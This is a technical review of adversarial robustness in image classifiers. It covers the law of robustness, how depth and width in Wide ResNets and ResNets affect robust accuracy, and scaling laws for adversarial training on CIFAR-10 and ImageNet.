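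The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest gradient among the ten attack steps throughout TRADES training and found that it was larger in wider networks. But larger gradients don't always mean less stable predictions, because rescaling the output scores changes the gradients without changing the predictions.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke approached the question from the other direction and asked how many parameters a network must have if its output is to change slowly everywhere. A function's Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the Euclidean length of the change in its input. Their law concerns a function f with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values. It makes three assumptions:

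- **Parameters.** The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke show that networks with three layers can break the law if their weights are unlimited.
- **Inputs.** The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. It holds for high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere.
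- **Labels.** The labels contain some noise, with average variance σ² > 0, so that nobody can predict them perfectly from the inputs.

Suppose that f fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − τ for some τ > 0. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ constant · (τ/σ) · √( nd / p )

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant Λ matches n random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function's output is nearly constant, so it can't often be near +1 and also often near −1. One of those events has a probability of at most about exp(−d/Λ²), and the chance of matching all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). A class with p parameters behaves like roughly eᵖ different functions, so p must be at least about nd/Λ² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of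 fitting the labels.

A few parameters per example can therefore fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. No stronger general lower bound is possible, because Bubeck and Sellke also construct a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters. A small network trained to imitate a large one is subject to the same limit.

For networks with one hidden layer, p is roughly the width m times d. The d cancels and the bound becomes √(n/m), so fitting the data smoothly takes about one hidden unit per training example. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this version for ReLU, up to a logarithmic factor, with no limit on the weights. The proof relies on the corner in ReLU's graph and does not extend directly to smooth activations.

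### Does the law fit CIFAR-10?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, about a quarter of nd, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million, about 1.7 times nd. The factor √(nd/p) is 2.05 for the smaller network and 0.76 for the larger. By this count, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of 2020 were about the size at which a smooth fit first becomes possible.

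This match is much looser than it looks, partly because the number of pixels is only an upper limit on the relevant dimension. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension were also 40, the threshold would be 2 million parameters, and WRN-28-10 would have eighteen times that many. However, data confined to a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension, which would raise the threshold.

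Bubeck and Sellke's examples show how much the threshold depends on the choice of effective dimension. For MNIST, they assume a dimension between 15 and 150 and get a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters, while the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust between about 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume 14 million images and a dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Using the cited estimate of 40 for the dimension instead gives 560 million. Most robust ImageNet classifiers train on the thousand-class subset, which has about 1.3 million images. The same calculation for that subset gives about 50 million parameters, only twice the size of a ResNet-50. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative.

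Label noise is equally hard to estimate. Few CIFAR-10 labels are random, and without noise the law gives no lower bound. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the ordinary test error of a good network as the noise level, which would be about 4% on CIFAR-10. The law then applies only to a network whose error on clean training images is below that level. They point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the law's conclusion, and many groups do stop adversarial training early.

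The effect of extra data also shows that comparing p with nd is a poor way to predict robust accuracy. Dai and colleagues added six million synthetic images, which raised nd 121-fold, to almost 19 billion. That put their ReLU WRN-28-10 about 500 times below the threshold, yet its robust accuracy rose by 13 points. This doesn't contradict the law, because the law doesn't cover a network that can't fit all the noise in so many images.

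The law also concerns regression and measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, while the experiments use classification and limit the change to each pixel. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes some of the law's mathematical assumptions. For a network with K outputs, the general lower bound becomes weaker by a factor of √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. Having enough parameters also does not guarantee smoothness. The paper cites a proof that one kind of model, in which only the last layer is trained on top of random features, stays non-robust however large it becomes.

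### From smoothness to robustness on new images

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust accuracy on test images, which is what the experiments measure. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer. Let R be the mean squared error on clean training examples, and let an attacker move each input by a distance of at most ρ. A function with Lipschitz constant Λ changes its output by at most Λρ under attack, so its error on the attacked training examples is at most (√R + Λρ)². On new examples its error can't fall below the noise σ², even without an attack. Therefore

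robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Λρ)²

If σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Λρ = 0.05, the error under attack is at most 0.0225 on the training set and at least 0.04 on new data. A function that fits noisy labels smoothly will always look more robust in training than it is. This resembles the overfitting that adversarial training shows in practice, although More and colleagues report no experiments.

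They also derive a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, this limit has the same order, n^(1/d), that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found without attacks. If only functions with a small error under attack are considered, it also depends on ρ. None of these results depends on the number of parameters, which enters only with an assumption such as isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 with d = 3,072 and 1.3 with d = 40, so it hardly grows with the size of the dataset. This work therefore connects smoothness to robust generalization but doesn't show that width improves robust generalization.

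*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the law for classifiers. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which doesn't change when the outputs are rescaled. If a classifier fits its training labels better than the noise should allow, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when the dimension d is high. Such a classifier must therefore have a boundary very close to typical images if it has about as many parameters as training examples, and a large average distance requires about nd parameters.

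The result gives an upper bound that rises with network size, and a large network could still fall far below it. But von Berg and colleagues also measured fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and both the average distance to the boundary and test accuracy grew with width. Wu and colleagues found that perturbation stability fell with width. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the average distance can rise while more images fall within a fixed distance of the boundary, and the two groups trained different kinds of network.

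A wider network could still lose its advantage by overfitting, and many theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test accuracy grow with network size. *Concave Certificates* (2026) tested this with adversarially trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs per setting. Increasing the width or depth did not make the gap grow sharply. MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, so this is only weak evidence that wider networks avoid overfitting on harder datasets.

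### Zhu and colleagues' bounds on width, depth and initialization

The theory so far seems to conflict, since Wu and colleagues' bound gets worse with width while the law of robustness requires more parameters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two in *Robustness in deep learning*. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for a different quantity, which I will call average sensitivity.

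Average sensitivity is the expected change in the output, to first order, when a random perturbation of length ε moves the image, averaged over images and over the random initial weights. Smaller values are better. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers, m units per layer, d inputs and o outputs, Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on this quantity divided by ε. The bounds depend on the variance of the initial weights:

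| Initialization | Variance of hidden weights | Upper bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | ( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · (1/√2)^(L−2) |
| He | 2/m | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| Neural tangent kernel (NTK) | 2/m | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

In all three, width enters through √m · e^(−m/L³). This product rises until m = L³/2 and then falls towards zero, so extra width first worsens the bound, then improves it, and finally makes no difference. If the formula is taken at face value, the turning point is 32 units for a 4-layer network, 500 for a 10-layer one, and almost 20,000 for a 34-layer one. The widest stage of WRN-34-10 has only 640 channels, although channels in a convolutional network aren't equivalent to units in a fully connected one.

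The He and NTK bounds worsen polynomially with depth. With LeCun initialization, the bound halves with every two extra layers once the network is deep. That improvement comes mostly from the smaller scale of the weights. These networks have no bias terms, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant. Switching from He to LeCun initialization divides the weights in every layer by √2, which shrinks the outputs and their gradients together and leaves every predicted class unchanged. Zhu and colleagues note that the shrinking signal also makes deep networks hard to train.

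These bounds assume lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. Zhu and colleagues prove that width reduces sensitivity early in training in two-layer networks whose weights start very small and move far during training. Their experiments on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10, agree with the theory. As width increased, sensitivity rose and then fell under lazy training, but fell without first rising under non-lazy training.

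There are several reasons to doubt that the results carry over to adversarially trained networks:

- **Random perturbations are much weaker than attacks.** For a function that is locally a straight slope, a random perturbation changes the output by about 1/√d as much as the worst one of the same length. On CIFAR-10 that is a factor of about 55, and a network can be insensitive to random noise while an attack still succeeds.
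- **Adversarial training changes the gradients.** Its purpose is to find weights at which the worst perturbation does little harm. Averages over random initial weights give little information about such weights, and none of the networks in these experiments had adversarial training.
- **The architectures differ.** Wide ResNets have shortcuts and batch normalization, which largely cancels the scale of the weights before it. Much of the difference between the initializations may therefore disappear.

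Later theory has begun to include attacks but still assumes that the weights hardly change during training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) analyses regression with extremely wide networks. With early stopping, their error under attack shrinks at the best possible rate as the amount of training data grows. But for the smallest-norm solution that fits every training example exactly, the error under attack diverges. In this setting, even unlimited width doesn't protect a network that trains for too long. The analysis doesn't cover networks of finite width that learn new features during training, as the Wide ResNets in the experiments presumably do.

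## Is depth or width the better use of a fixed budget?

Depth is usually slightly better than width for robustness, but which stages of the network receive the extra blocks and channels matters at least as much. The budget can be a number of parameters or an amount of computation. In an ordinary Wide ResNet, both grow roughly in proportion to the number of blocks times the square of the widening factor k. When stages differ in their number of blocks or widening factor, parameters and computation are no longer proportional, and some well-known results look weaker when networks are compared at equal computation instead of equal parameter count.

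### Networks with identical stages

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, combining depths of 28, 34, 40 and 46 layers with widening factors of 10, 15 and 20. The two closest in size are WRN-28-20, with 145.8 million parameters, and WRN-46-15, with 147.4 million. Both took about five hours to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, had a robust accuracy of 52.74%, which was 0.96 points higher than the wider network's 51.78%. With 500,000 extra images, the deeper network led by 0.66 points.

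If these networks vary between runs as much as WRN-28-10 did, the two leads are about 2.9 and 1.9 standard deviations, so the second could be due to chance. The whole grid gives better evidence. Averaged over the three widths, going from 28 to 46 layers raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points and multiplied the parameters by 1.8. Averaged over the four depths, doubling k from 10 to 20 raised it by 1.3 points and multiplied the parameters by four. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore raised robust accuracy by about 1.4 points through added depth and 0.7 through added width. With the extra images, the gains were 1.2 and 0.9 points, a smaller advantage for depth.

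Much deeper networks can also be trained adversarially. Gowal and colleagues mention a WRN-106-8 that improved robustness on CIFAR-10, and a study in which Xie and Yuille scaled a ResNet to 638 layers on ImageNet. The ImageNet study was about depth, so we can't tell from it whether using the same budget for width would have worked better. Theory doesn't settle the question either, since Zhu and colleagues' bounds get worse with depth under the usual initialization.

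### Deeper and wider networks on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues scaled up their SiLU ResNet-50 in both depth and width. For width, they used ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet that splits the channels of each 3 × 3 convolution into 32 groups and connects only channels within the same group. Peng gives the parameter counts for four of the networks in *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, the supplement to *Robust Principles*. The count for ResNeXt-50-32x8d follows from its layout.

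| Network | Description | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Baseline | 26 million | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-101 | Twice as deep | 45 million | 72.9% (+3.2) | 45.5% (+3.2) |
| ResNet-152 | Three times as deep | 60 million | 73.9% (+4.2) | 46.0% (+3.7) |
| ResNeXt-50-32x4d | Twice as wide | 25 million | 71.2% (+1.5) | 42.5% (+0.2) |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d | Four times as wide | about 48 million | 73.6% (+3.9) | 45.1% (+2.8) |

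Doubling the width seems to have barely helped robustness here, but it added no parameters because of the grouping. A fairer comparison is between ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-50-32x8d, which are close in size. ResNet-101, the deeper network, was 0.4 points more robust, while the wider ResNeXt was 0.7 points more accurate on clean images. Both differences are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate width because grouping also changes the block in other ways.

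With ReLU, the gap between the gains from depth and width was larger. Going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-152 added 6.4 points of robust accuracy, while going to the wider ResNeXt-50-32x8d added 3.7. But the ReLU ResNet-152 reached 39.4%, which is 2.9 points below the SiLU ResNet-50, a model with less than half as many parameters. Xie and colleagues concluded that scaling up is less effective than replacing ReLU. This conclusion may not hold for a better-trained ReLU baseline.

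Depth also did better than width in another set of ReLU networks. In the results Peng lists for fast one-step training, ResNet-152 scored 35.9% under PGD-10 with 60 million parameters, while WRN-50-2, a ResNet-50 with twice as many channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions, scored 34.1% with 69 million. ResNet-152 also had the higher clean accuracy, 61.6% against 60.7%. In the same set, ResNeXt-50-32x4d was 2.7 points more robust than ResNet-50, whereas Xie and colleagues had found a gain of only 0.2 points. The value of ResNeXt's kind of width therefore depends heavily on the activation or the training recipe.

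### Where the capacity should go

All the comparisons so far scale the whole network at once. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of each stage independently. They started from WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each, and trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as accuracy under PGD-20.

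The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had 22.2 million parameters, about half as many as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage. When the team varied one stage and kept five blocks in the other two, removing blocks from the first or second stage reduced robustness, while removing them from the third increased it.

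Width behaved much the same way. Cutting the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to 55.0% and left 17 million parameters. But deleting the last stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by two points, and cutting it to one block with a widening factor of 2 only matched the original network, though with 70% fewer parameters.

The search also found differences of about six points between networks with around 20 million parameters. Differences in computation probably explain some of that spread. A convolution applies each weight at every position of the image it works on, so a weight in the first stage is used at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions and one in the third at only 8 × 8 = 64. The winning 9-7-1 network has exactly as many convolutional weights as a 1-1-3 network that was also in the search, but it does about four times as much computation. It also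 does about 14% more computation than WRN-34-10, with half the parameters. Narrowing the last stage to a width factor of 4 is a more convincing improvement because it also cuts computation by 28%.

The same problem affects the large network that Huang, Wang and colleagues recommend, WRN-34-R, which has 34 layers and widening factors of 20, 20 and 8. It has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12 (68.1 million against 66.5 million). Under AutoAttack, it was more robust than WRN-34-12 by 0.9 points with the standard objective and 1.6 with TRADES. But it needs 19.1 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each) per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12.

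Huang, Lu and colleagues later retrained both networks three times with TRADES, along with the uniform WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion multiply–adds.

| Network | Parameters | Multiply–adds | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% | 56.08% | 25.47% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63% | 56.78% | 26.28% |
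| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 85.80% | 53.23% | 58.78% | 26.31% |

WRN-34-R's advantage on CIFAR-10 is 1.3 points at equal parameters and 0.6 at nearly equal computation. On CIFAR-100, its advantage in robustness disappears when computation is matched. WRN-34-R still achieves these results with about half the parameters, which helps if memory is limited, but computation is usually the tighter constraint in adversarial training.

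### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result through the network's Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network whose weights in layer j are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σⱼ, they bound the expected constant by

L ≤ product over layers j of ( √hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the number of units in layer j. The bound comes from multiplying the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch its input. More units make each factor larger, and more layers add factors, so the bound grows with width and exponentially with depth. A network therefore needs enough capacity to fit perturbed images but should avoid unnecessary capacity, which lets perturbations grow.

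The bound doesn't explain why the last stage is special. If σⱼ stays the same, narrowing a stage by a given proportion shrinks its factors by the same ratio, whichever stage it is. In the convolutional version of the bound, each factor is roughly proportional to the image's side length times the square root of the number of channels. In WRN-34-10, this product is 32 × √160 ≈ 405 in the first stage and 8 × √640 ≈ 202 in the third, so removing a layer from the first stage should lower the bound about twice as much as removing one from the third. But experiments found that removing first-stage layers hurts. Common initializations also make σⱼ smaller in wider layers, in proportion to 1/√hⱼ, which cancels the effect of width on the bound.

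Measurements on the trained networks support part of the explanation. For each test image, Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD-20 to search for the largest ratio of output change to pixel change, then averaged these ratios to estimate the Lipschitz constant. Shrinking the last stage lowered this estimate for the whole network and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage lowered it for that stage's own blocks but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it for the whole network but improved neither stability nor robustness, so a smaller Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself to improve either. The team conjecture that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

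A simpler possibility is that the last stage, which holds most of a uniform network's weights, makes overfitting worse, but the results for WRN-34-R give this little support. With the standard objective, WRN-34-R's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.3 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, compared with 3.1 for WRN-34-12. The two networks have similar numbers of parameters, though, so overfitting could still explain some of the gain when shrinking the last stage makes the whole network smaller.

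### A ratio between depth and width

Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of their best depths and best widths, but none beat simply narrowing the last stage. Huang, Lu and colleagues later ran a larger search on CIFAR-10, using TRADES. They trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks per stage and 512 with different widths per stage.

They found no substantial correlation between robust accuracy and total depth or total width, although networks of similar cost differed a great deal. The best ones at each total had a common shape. They split most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had fewer in the third, and their second stage was the widest relative to its usual size. Averaging over the top-ranked networks gave

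- blocks per stage in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1
- widening factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.

With these proportions fixed, Huang, Lu and colleagues varied the balance between depth and width while keeping computation constant. They measured depth's share as total blocks divided by the sum of total blocks and total widening factors. Robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7 and then fell rapidly, which gives the rule of seven parts depth to three parts width. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its share is only 0.29.

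Total depth barely predicts robustness, while the ratio of depth to width matters a lot, because the two experiments added depth differently. In the first search, the extra blocks could go anywhere. A block in the last stage adds as much to total depth as one in the first, but it may lower robustness instead of raising it, so the two effects partly cancel. The second experiment put the blocks in good places and removed channels elsewhere to offset each one. A rank correlation would also understate the relationship if robustness rises and then falls as depth increases.

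Uniform networks become more robust as they grow, but slowly. In the TRADES experiments, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.8%. Changing how capacity is distributed can easily hide an effect that small.

Huang, Lu and colleagues report that their scaling rule alone gained about 2 to 2.5 points over standard Wide ResNets. Their smallest scaled network was more robust than WRN-70-16 and used a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation. They also designed a new residual block, whose contribution to leaderboard results is separate from that of the scaling rule.

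### One budget worked through

Suppose the budget is WRN-28-10's 5.2 billion multiply–adds. (The figure of 10.5 billion operations from Debenedetti and colleagues counts multiplications and additions separately.) Under the 7 : 3 rule, the stages have 2x, 2x and x blocks and widening factors of 2y, 2.5y and y. The totals are 5x blocks and 5.5y of width, so

5x / 5.5y = 7/3, which gives x ≈ 2.57y

A block with widening factor k has two 3 × 3 convolutions. In the first stage they have 18 × (16k)² weights, which the network applies at 1,024 positions, for about 4.7 million × k² multiply–adds. Later stages cost the same per block, because each has four times as many weights and a quarter as many positions as the one before. The total is therefore about

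4.7 million × [ 2x(2y)² + 2x(2.5y)² + xy² ] = 4.7 million × 21.5xy²

Setting this equal to 5.2 billion gives y ≈ 2.7 and x ≈ 7.0. The stages should have 13.9, 13.9 and 7.0 blocks and widening factors of 5.4, 6.8 and 2.7. These round to 14, 14 and 7 blocks and factors of 5, 7 and 3, the values Huang, Lu and colleagues list for a budget of 5 billion.

The resulting network has 74 layers instead of 28 and about half the parameters. Even with equal computation, a deeper network may take longer to train because it has more steps that must run one after another.

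The numbers 7 and 3 depend on the units. Counting convolutional layers instead of blocks, for example, would change the ratio to 14 : 3 without changing the network. Under the rule, x is always 2.57 times y, so depth and width should increase together, each with roughly the cube root of the computation. A network with eight times the budget should have twice as many blocks and channels.

### The width-to-depth range

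Peng and colleagues wanted a rule that would also work for the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. For each stage except the last, they divide the number of channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions by its number of blocks. The width–depth ratio is the average of these values. In ResNet-50, the first three stages have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so the ratio is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32.

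The team sampled networks at random with three to six stages and about 26 million parameters, and trained them on ImageNet with the fast one-step method. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. The most accurate tenth of the networks at each of three perturbation limits had ranges of ratios that overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 is much too wide for its depth by this measure.

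Reshaping ResNet-50 to a ratio of 9.0 raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.6% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.9%. Both gains are far larger than the variation between training runs. However, the published layout of the reshaped network doesn't match its stated size. It has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks with 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, which would give about 8 million parameters with ResNet-50's usual block, not the stated 26 million. The network may use a different block, or the widths may be on another scale, in which case the ratio would also be wrong. The layouts of the team's Wide ResNets do match their stated sizes.

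### Agreement and disagreement between the rules

The table shows all three rules applied to networks near the size of WRN-28-10. The parameter and computation figures for the redesigned networks are calculated from their layouts and exclude the extra components that Peng and colleagues add to their blocks.

| | WRN-28-10 | Huang, Wang and colleagues | Huang, Lu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
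|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks per stage | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 14, 14, 7 | 14, 16, 3 |
| Widening factors | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 4 | 5, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Parameters | 36.5 million | 17 million | 19 million | 37 million |
| Multiply–adds | 5.2 billion | 4.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 9.7 billion |
| Computation in last stage | 34% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| Depth share (rule: 0.7) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
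| Width–depth ratio (range: 7.5 to 13.5) | 60 | 48 | 10.9 | 12.6 |

All three rules cut the last stage from a third of the computation to less than a tenth. One narrows the stage, one gives it fewer and narrower blocks, and one leaves it only three blocks at full width. Deep and narrow first two stages are recommended under both of the later rules. The 7 : 3 network also falls inside Peng and colleagues' range, although the two groups used different datasets and training methods.

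The 2021 rule, by contrast, leaves those first two stages as wide as before, and its larger version, WRN-34-R, makes them wider still, with a width–depth ratio of 96. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that their smallest scaled network is about as robust as WRN-34-R with 3.8 times less computation, which suggests that WRN-34-R devotes too much computation to width. Peng's comparison also supports this, since a redesigned network of similar size scored 1.75 points higher than WRN-34-R under AutoAttack. But that network also has SiLU and other new components, so the gain can't be attributed to its shape alone.

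The 7 : 3 rule halves the parameters while keeping computation constant, whereas Peng and colleagues keep parameters constant and nearly double the computation. Some of the robustness their redesigned Wide ResNets gain may therefore come from the extra computation, as well as from the better shape and new components. If computation is the limit, the 7 : 3 rule has more direct evidence, but only from short training runs on small images.

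### Does clean accuracy prefer the same shape?

Changes to depth and width that improve robust accuracy mostly improve clean accuracy too, as long as the training is adversarial. In Peng and colleagues' search, clean accuracy followed the same trend as robust accuracy, and reshaping ResNet-50 improved both. Robust accuracy gained more, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose from 55% to 59%. WRN-34-R also beat WRN-46-14 on clean images at about equal computation, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. A smaller last stage therefore also improves clean accuracy, which was its only clear benefit on CIFAR-100.

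The choice between depth and width is less clear for clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' matched pair differed by only about 0.15 points on clean images. The wider network was ahead when trained without extra data, and the deeper one was ahead when extra data was added. On ImageNet, ResNeXt-50-32x8d had better clean accuracy than the similarly sized ResNet-101 but was less robust. In ordinary training, the wider network in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's matched pair did better, which may help explain why robustness researchers adopted such wide networks.

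### Growing a compact network during training

All these rules fix the network's shape before training begins. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead start with a smaller ResNet-18 and add channels inside its residual blocks during adversarial training. They estimate how fully each block uses its channels on perturbed images, then add channels to the blocks that use theirs most fully. The estimate uses effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a block's outputs occupy.

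On CIFAR-10, the final network reached 56.9% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18. It used 1.009 times as much computation and had 21% fewer parameters. Each weight must therefore be used at more positions on average, so the method must have shifted capacity towards the earlier, higher-resolution stages. This agrees with the rules that shrink the last stage, although the method did not include such a rule.

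Choosing where to put the channels added only about 0.4 points of the 5.2-point gain, however. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that grew in a fixed order and ended as an ordinary ResNet-18, and it still reached 56.5%. The other 4.8 points combine the effects of gradual growth and a method that smooths the loss as the weights change, which both grown versions use and the ordinary baseline lacks. For a network this small, the training method seems to matter much more than how the final budget is divided.

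## How fast does robust accuracy grow with network size, compared with clean accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, ten times as much training computation adds roughly one to three percentage points of robust accuracy, and doubling the size of a large network adds about one. Clean accuracy doesn't grow much faster in the same networks, but it starts far higher. Large adversarially trained networks can therefore come close to ordinary ones on clean images but still misclassify many of those images under attack.

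### A power law in computation

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They combined four sizes of Wide ResNet, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with ReLU or GELU, the standard objective or TRADES, and one to ten attack steps. Training lasted 100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging, and some runs added a million synthetic images. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times as much computation as the cheapest. The team divided this range into 19 bins, kept the run with the best accuracy under AutoAttack in each, and fitted

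accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

where FLOPs is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The constant 50.86 depends on the unit of computation, but the exponent does not.

With the published exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would reach 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take (70/60)^100, or about five million, times the computation. This last figure is very rough because the exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015, which rounds to about the same value, would give a factor nearer 30,000.

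A small exponent can still mean a large drop in errors when accuracy is already high. If an ordinary classifier with 95% accuracy improved by the same factor of 1.023, it would reach 97.2% and make 44% fewer errors. For a network at 60% robust accuracy, that factor removes only 3.5% of the errors. Debenedetti and colleagues note that standard training benefits much more from computation but give no exponent for it, so their study doesn't provide a direct comparison.

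The fit also combines network size with everything else that adds computation, such as more attack steps or longer training. It explains about three quarters of the variation between the best runs (R² = 0.76). The best network reached only 60.14%, and attempts to reproduce earlier published results did not fully succeed, so a better training recipe might have given a steeper curve. As computation increased, runs with synthetic data also improved faster than those without.

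### A law for parameters and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues separated the effects of network size and amount of data in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, all using SiLU activations and TRADES with ten attack steps. They used 5 million to 100 million training images, all synthetic, and each network saw almost every image only once.

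The images came from three generative models. By varying the number of generation steps, the team obtained seven levels of quality, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This is a measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and it is zero for a perfect match. The best images had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54. The team then fitted

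L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack | |
| N | Number of parameters | |
| D | Number of training images | |
| A, α | Size of the loss that a larger network can remove, and how fast it shrinks | 6.69 and 0.24 |
| B′, β | The same for more training images | 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and 0.23 |
| E′ | Loss that remains however large N and D become | 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16 |

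This β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES. Better images lower the floor E′ and raise B′, so adding images can remove more of the loss.

For a network with 79 million parameters trained on 300 million images of the best quality, the parameter term is 0.085, the data term is about 0.085, and the floor is 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss L to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which fitted their networks closely (R² = 0.98) and gives 71.0% here. These accuracies are for the PGD attack and are about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack would give.

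Doubling the parameters multiplies the first term by 2^−0.24, or about 0.85. For this network, that raises accuracy by 1.0 point, and a second doubling adds 0.8. Without more data, making the network infinitely large would add only 6.4 points. The estimate for one doubling is close to what Gowal and colleagues measured with extra images.

### How to divide the computation

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. The constant is large mainly because one adversarial update requires about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary update, and each forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter. Of the 27 passes, the ten attack steps account for 20, an extra pass on the clean images for 1, and the TRADES update itself for 6.

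For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when

α · A/N^α = β · B′/D^β

Since α and β are almost equal, the best number of parameters and the best number of images grow with computation at almost the same rate, with published exponents of 0.48 and 0.52. Ten times the computation should therefore allow a network 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. With poor images, more of the computation should go to the network. Exponents estimated instead from the best run at each level of computation were 0.56 for parameters and 0.43 for images with a good generator, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst one.

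If the budget is divided this way, ten times the computation removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. For the example network, that adds 3.0 points of accuracy, compared with 1.7 points under Debenedetti and colleagues' law from the same starting point. The difference in data probably explains much of this gap, since Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as the budget grew.

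### The predicted plateau

With unlimited parameters and perfect synthetic images, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. This is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. For unlimited images of the quality their best generator produces, the same calculation gives about 84%.

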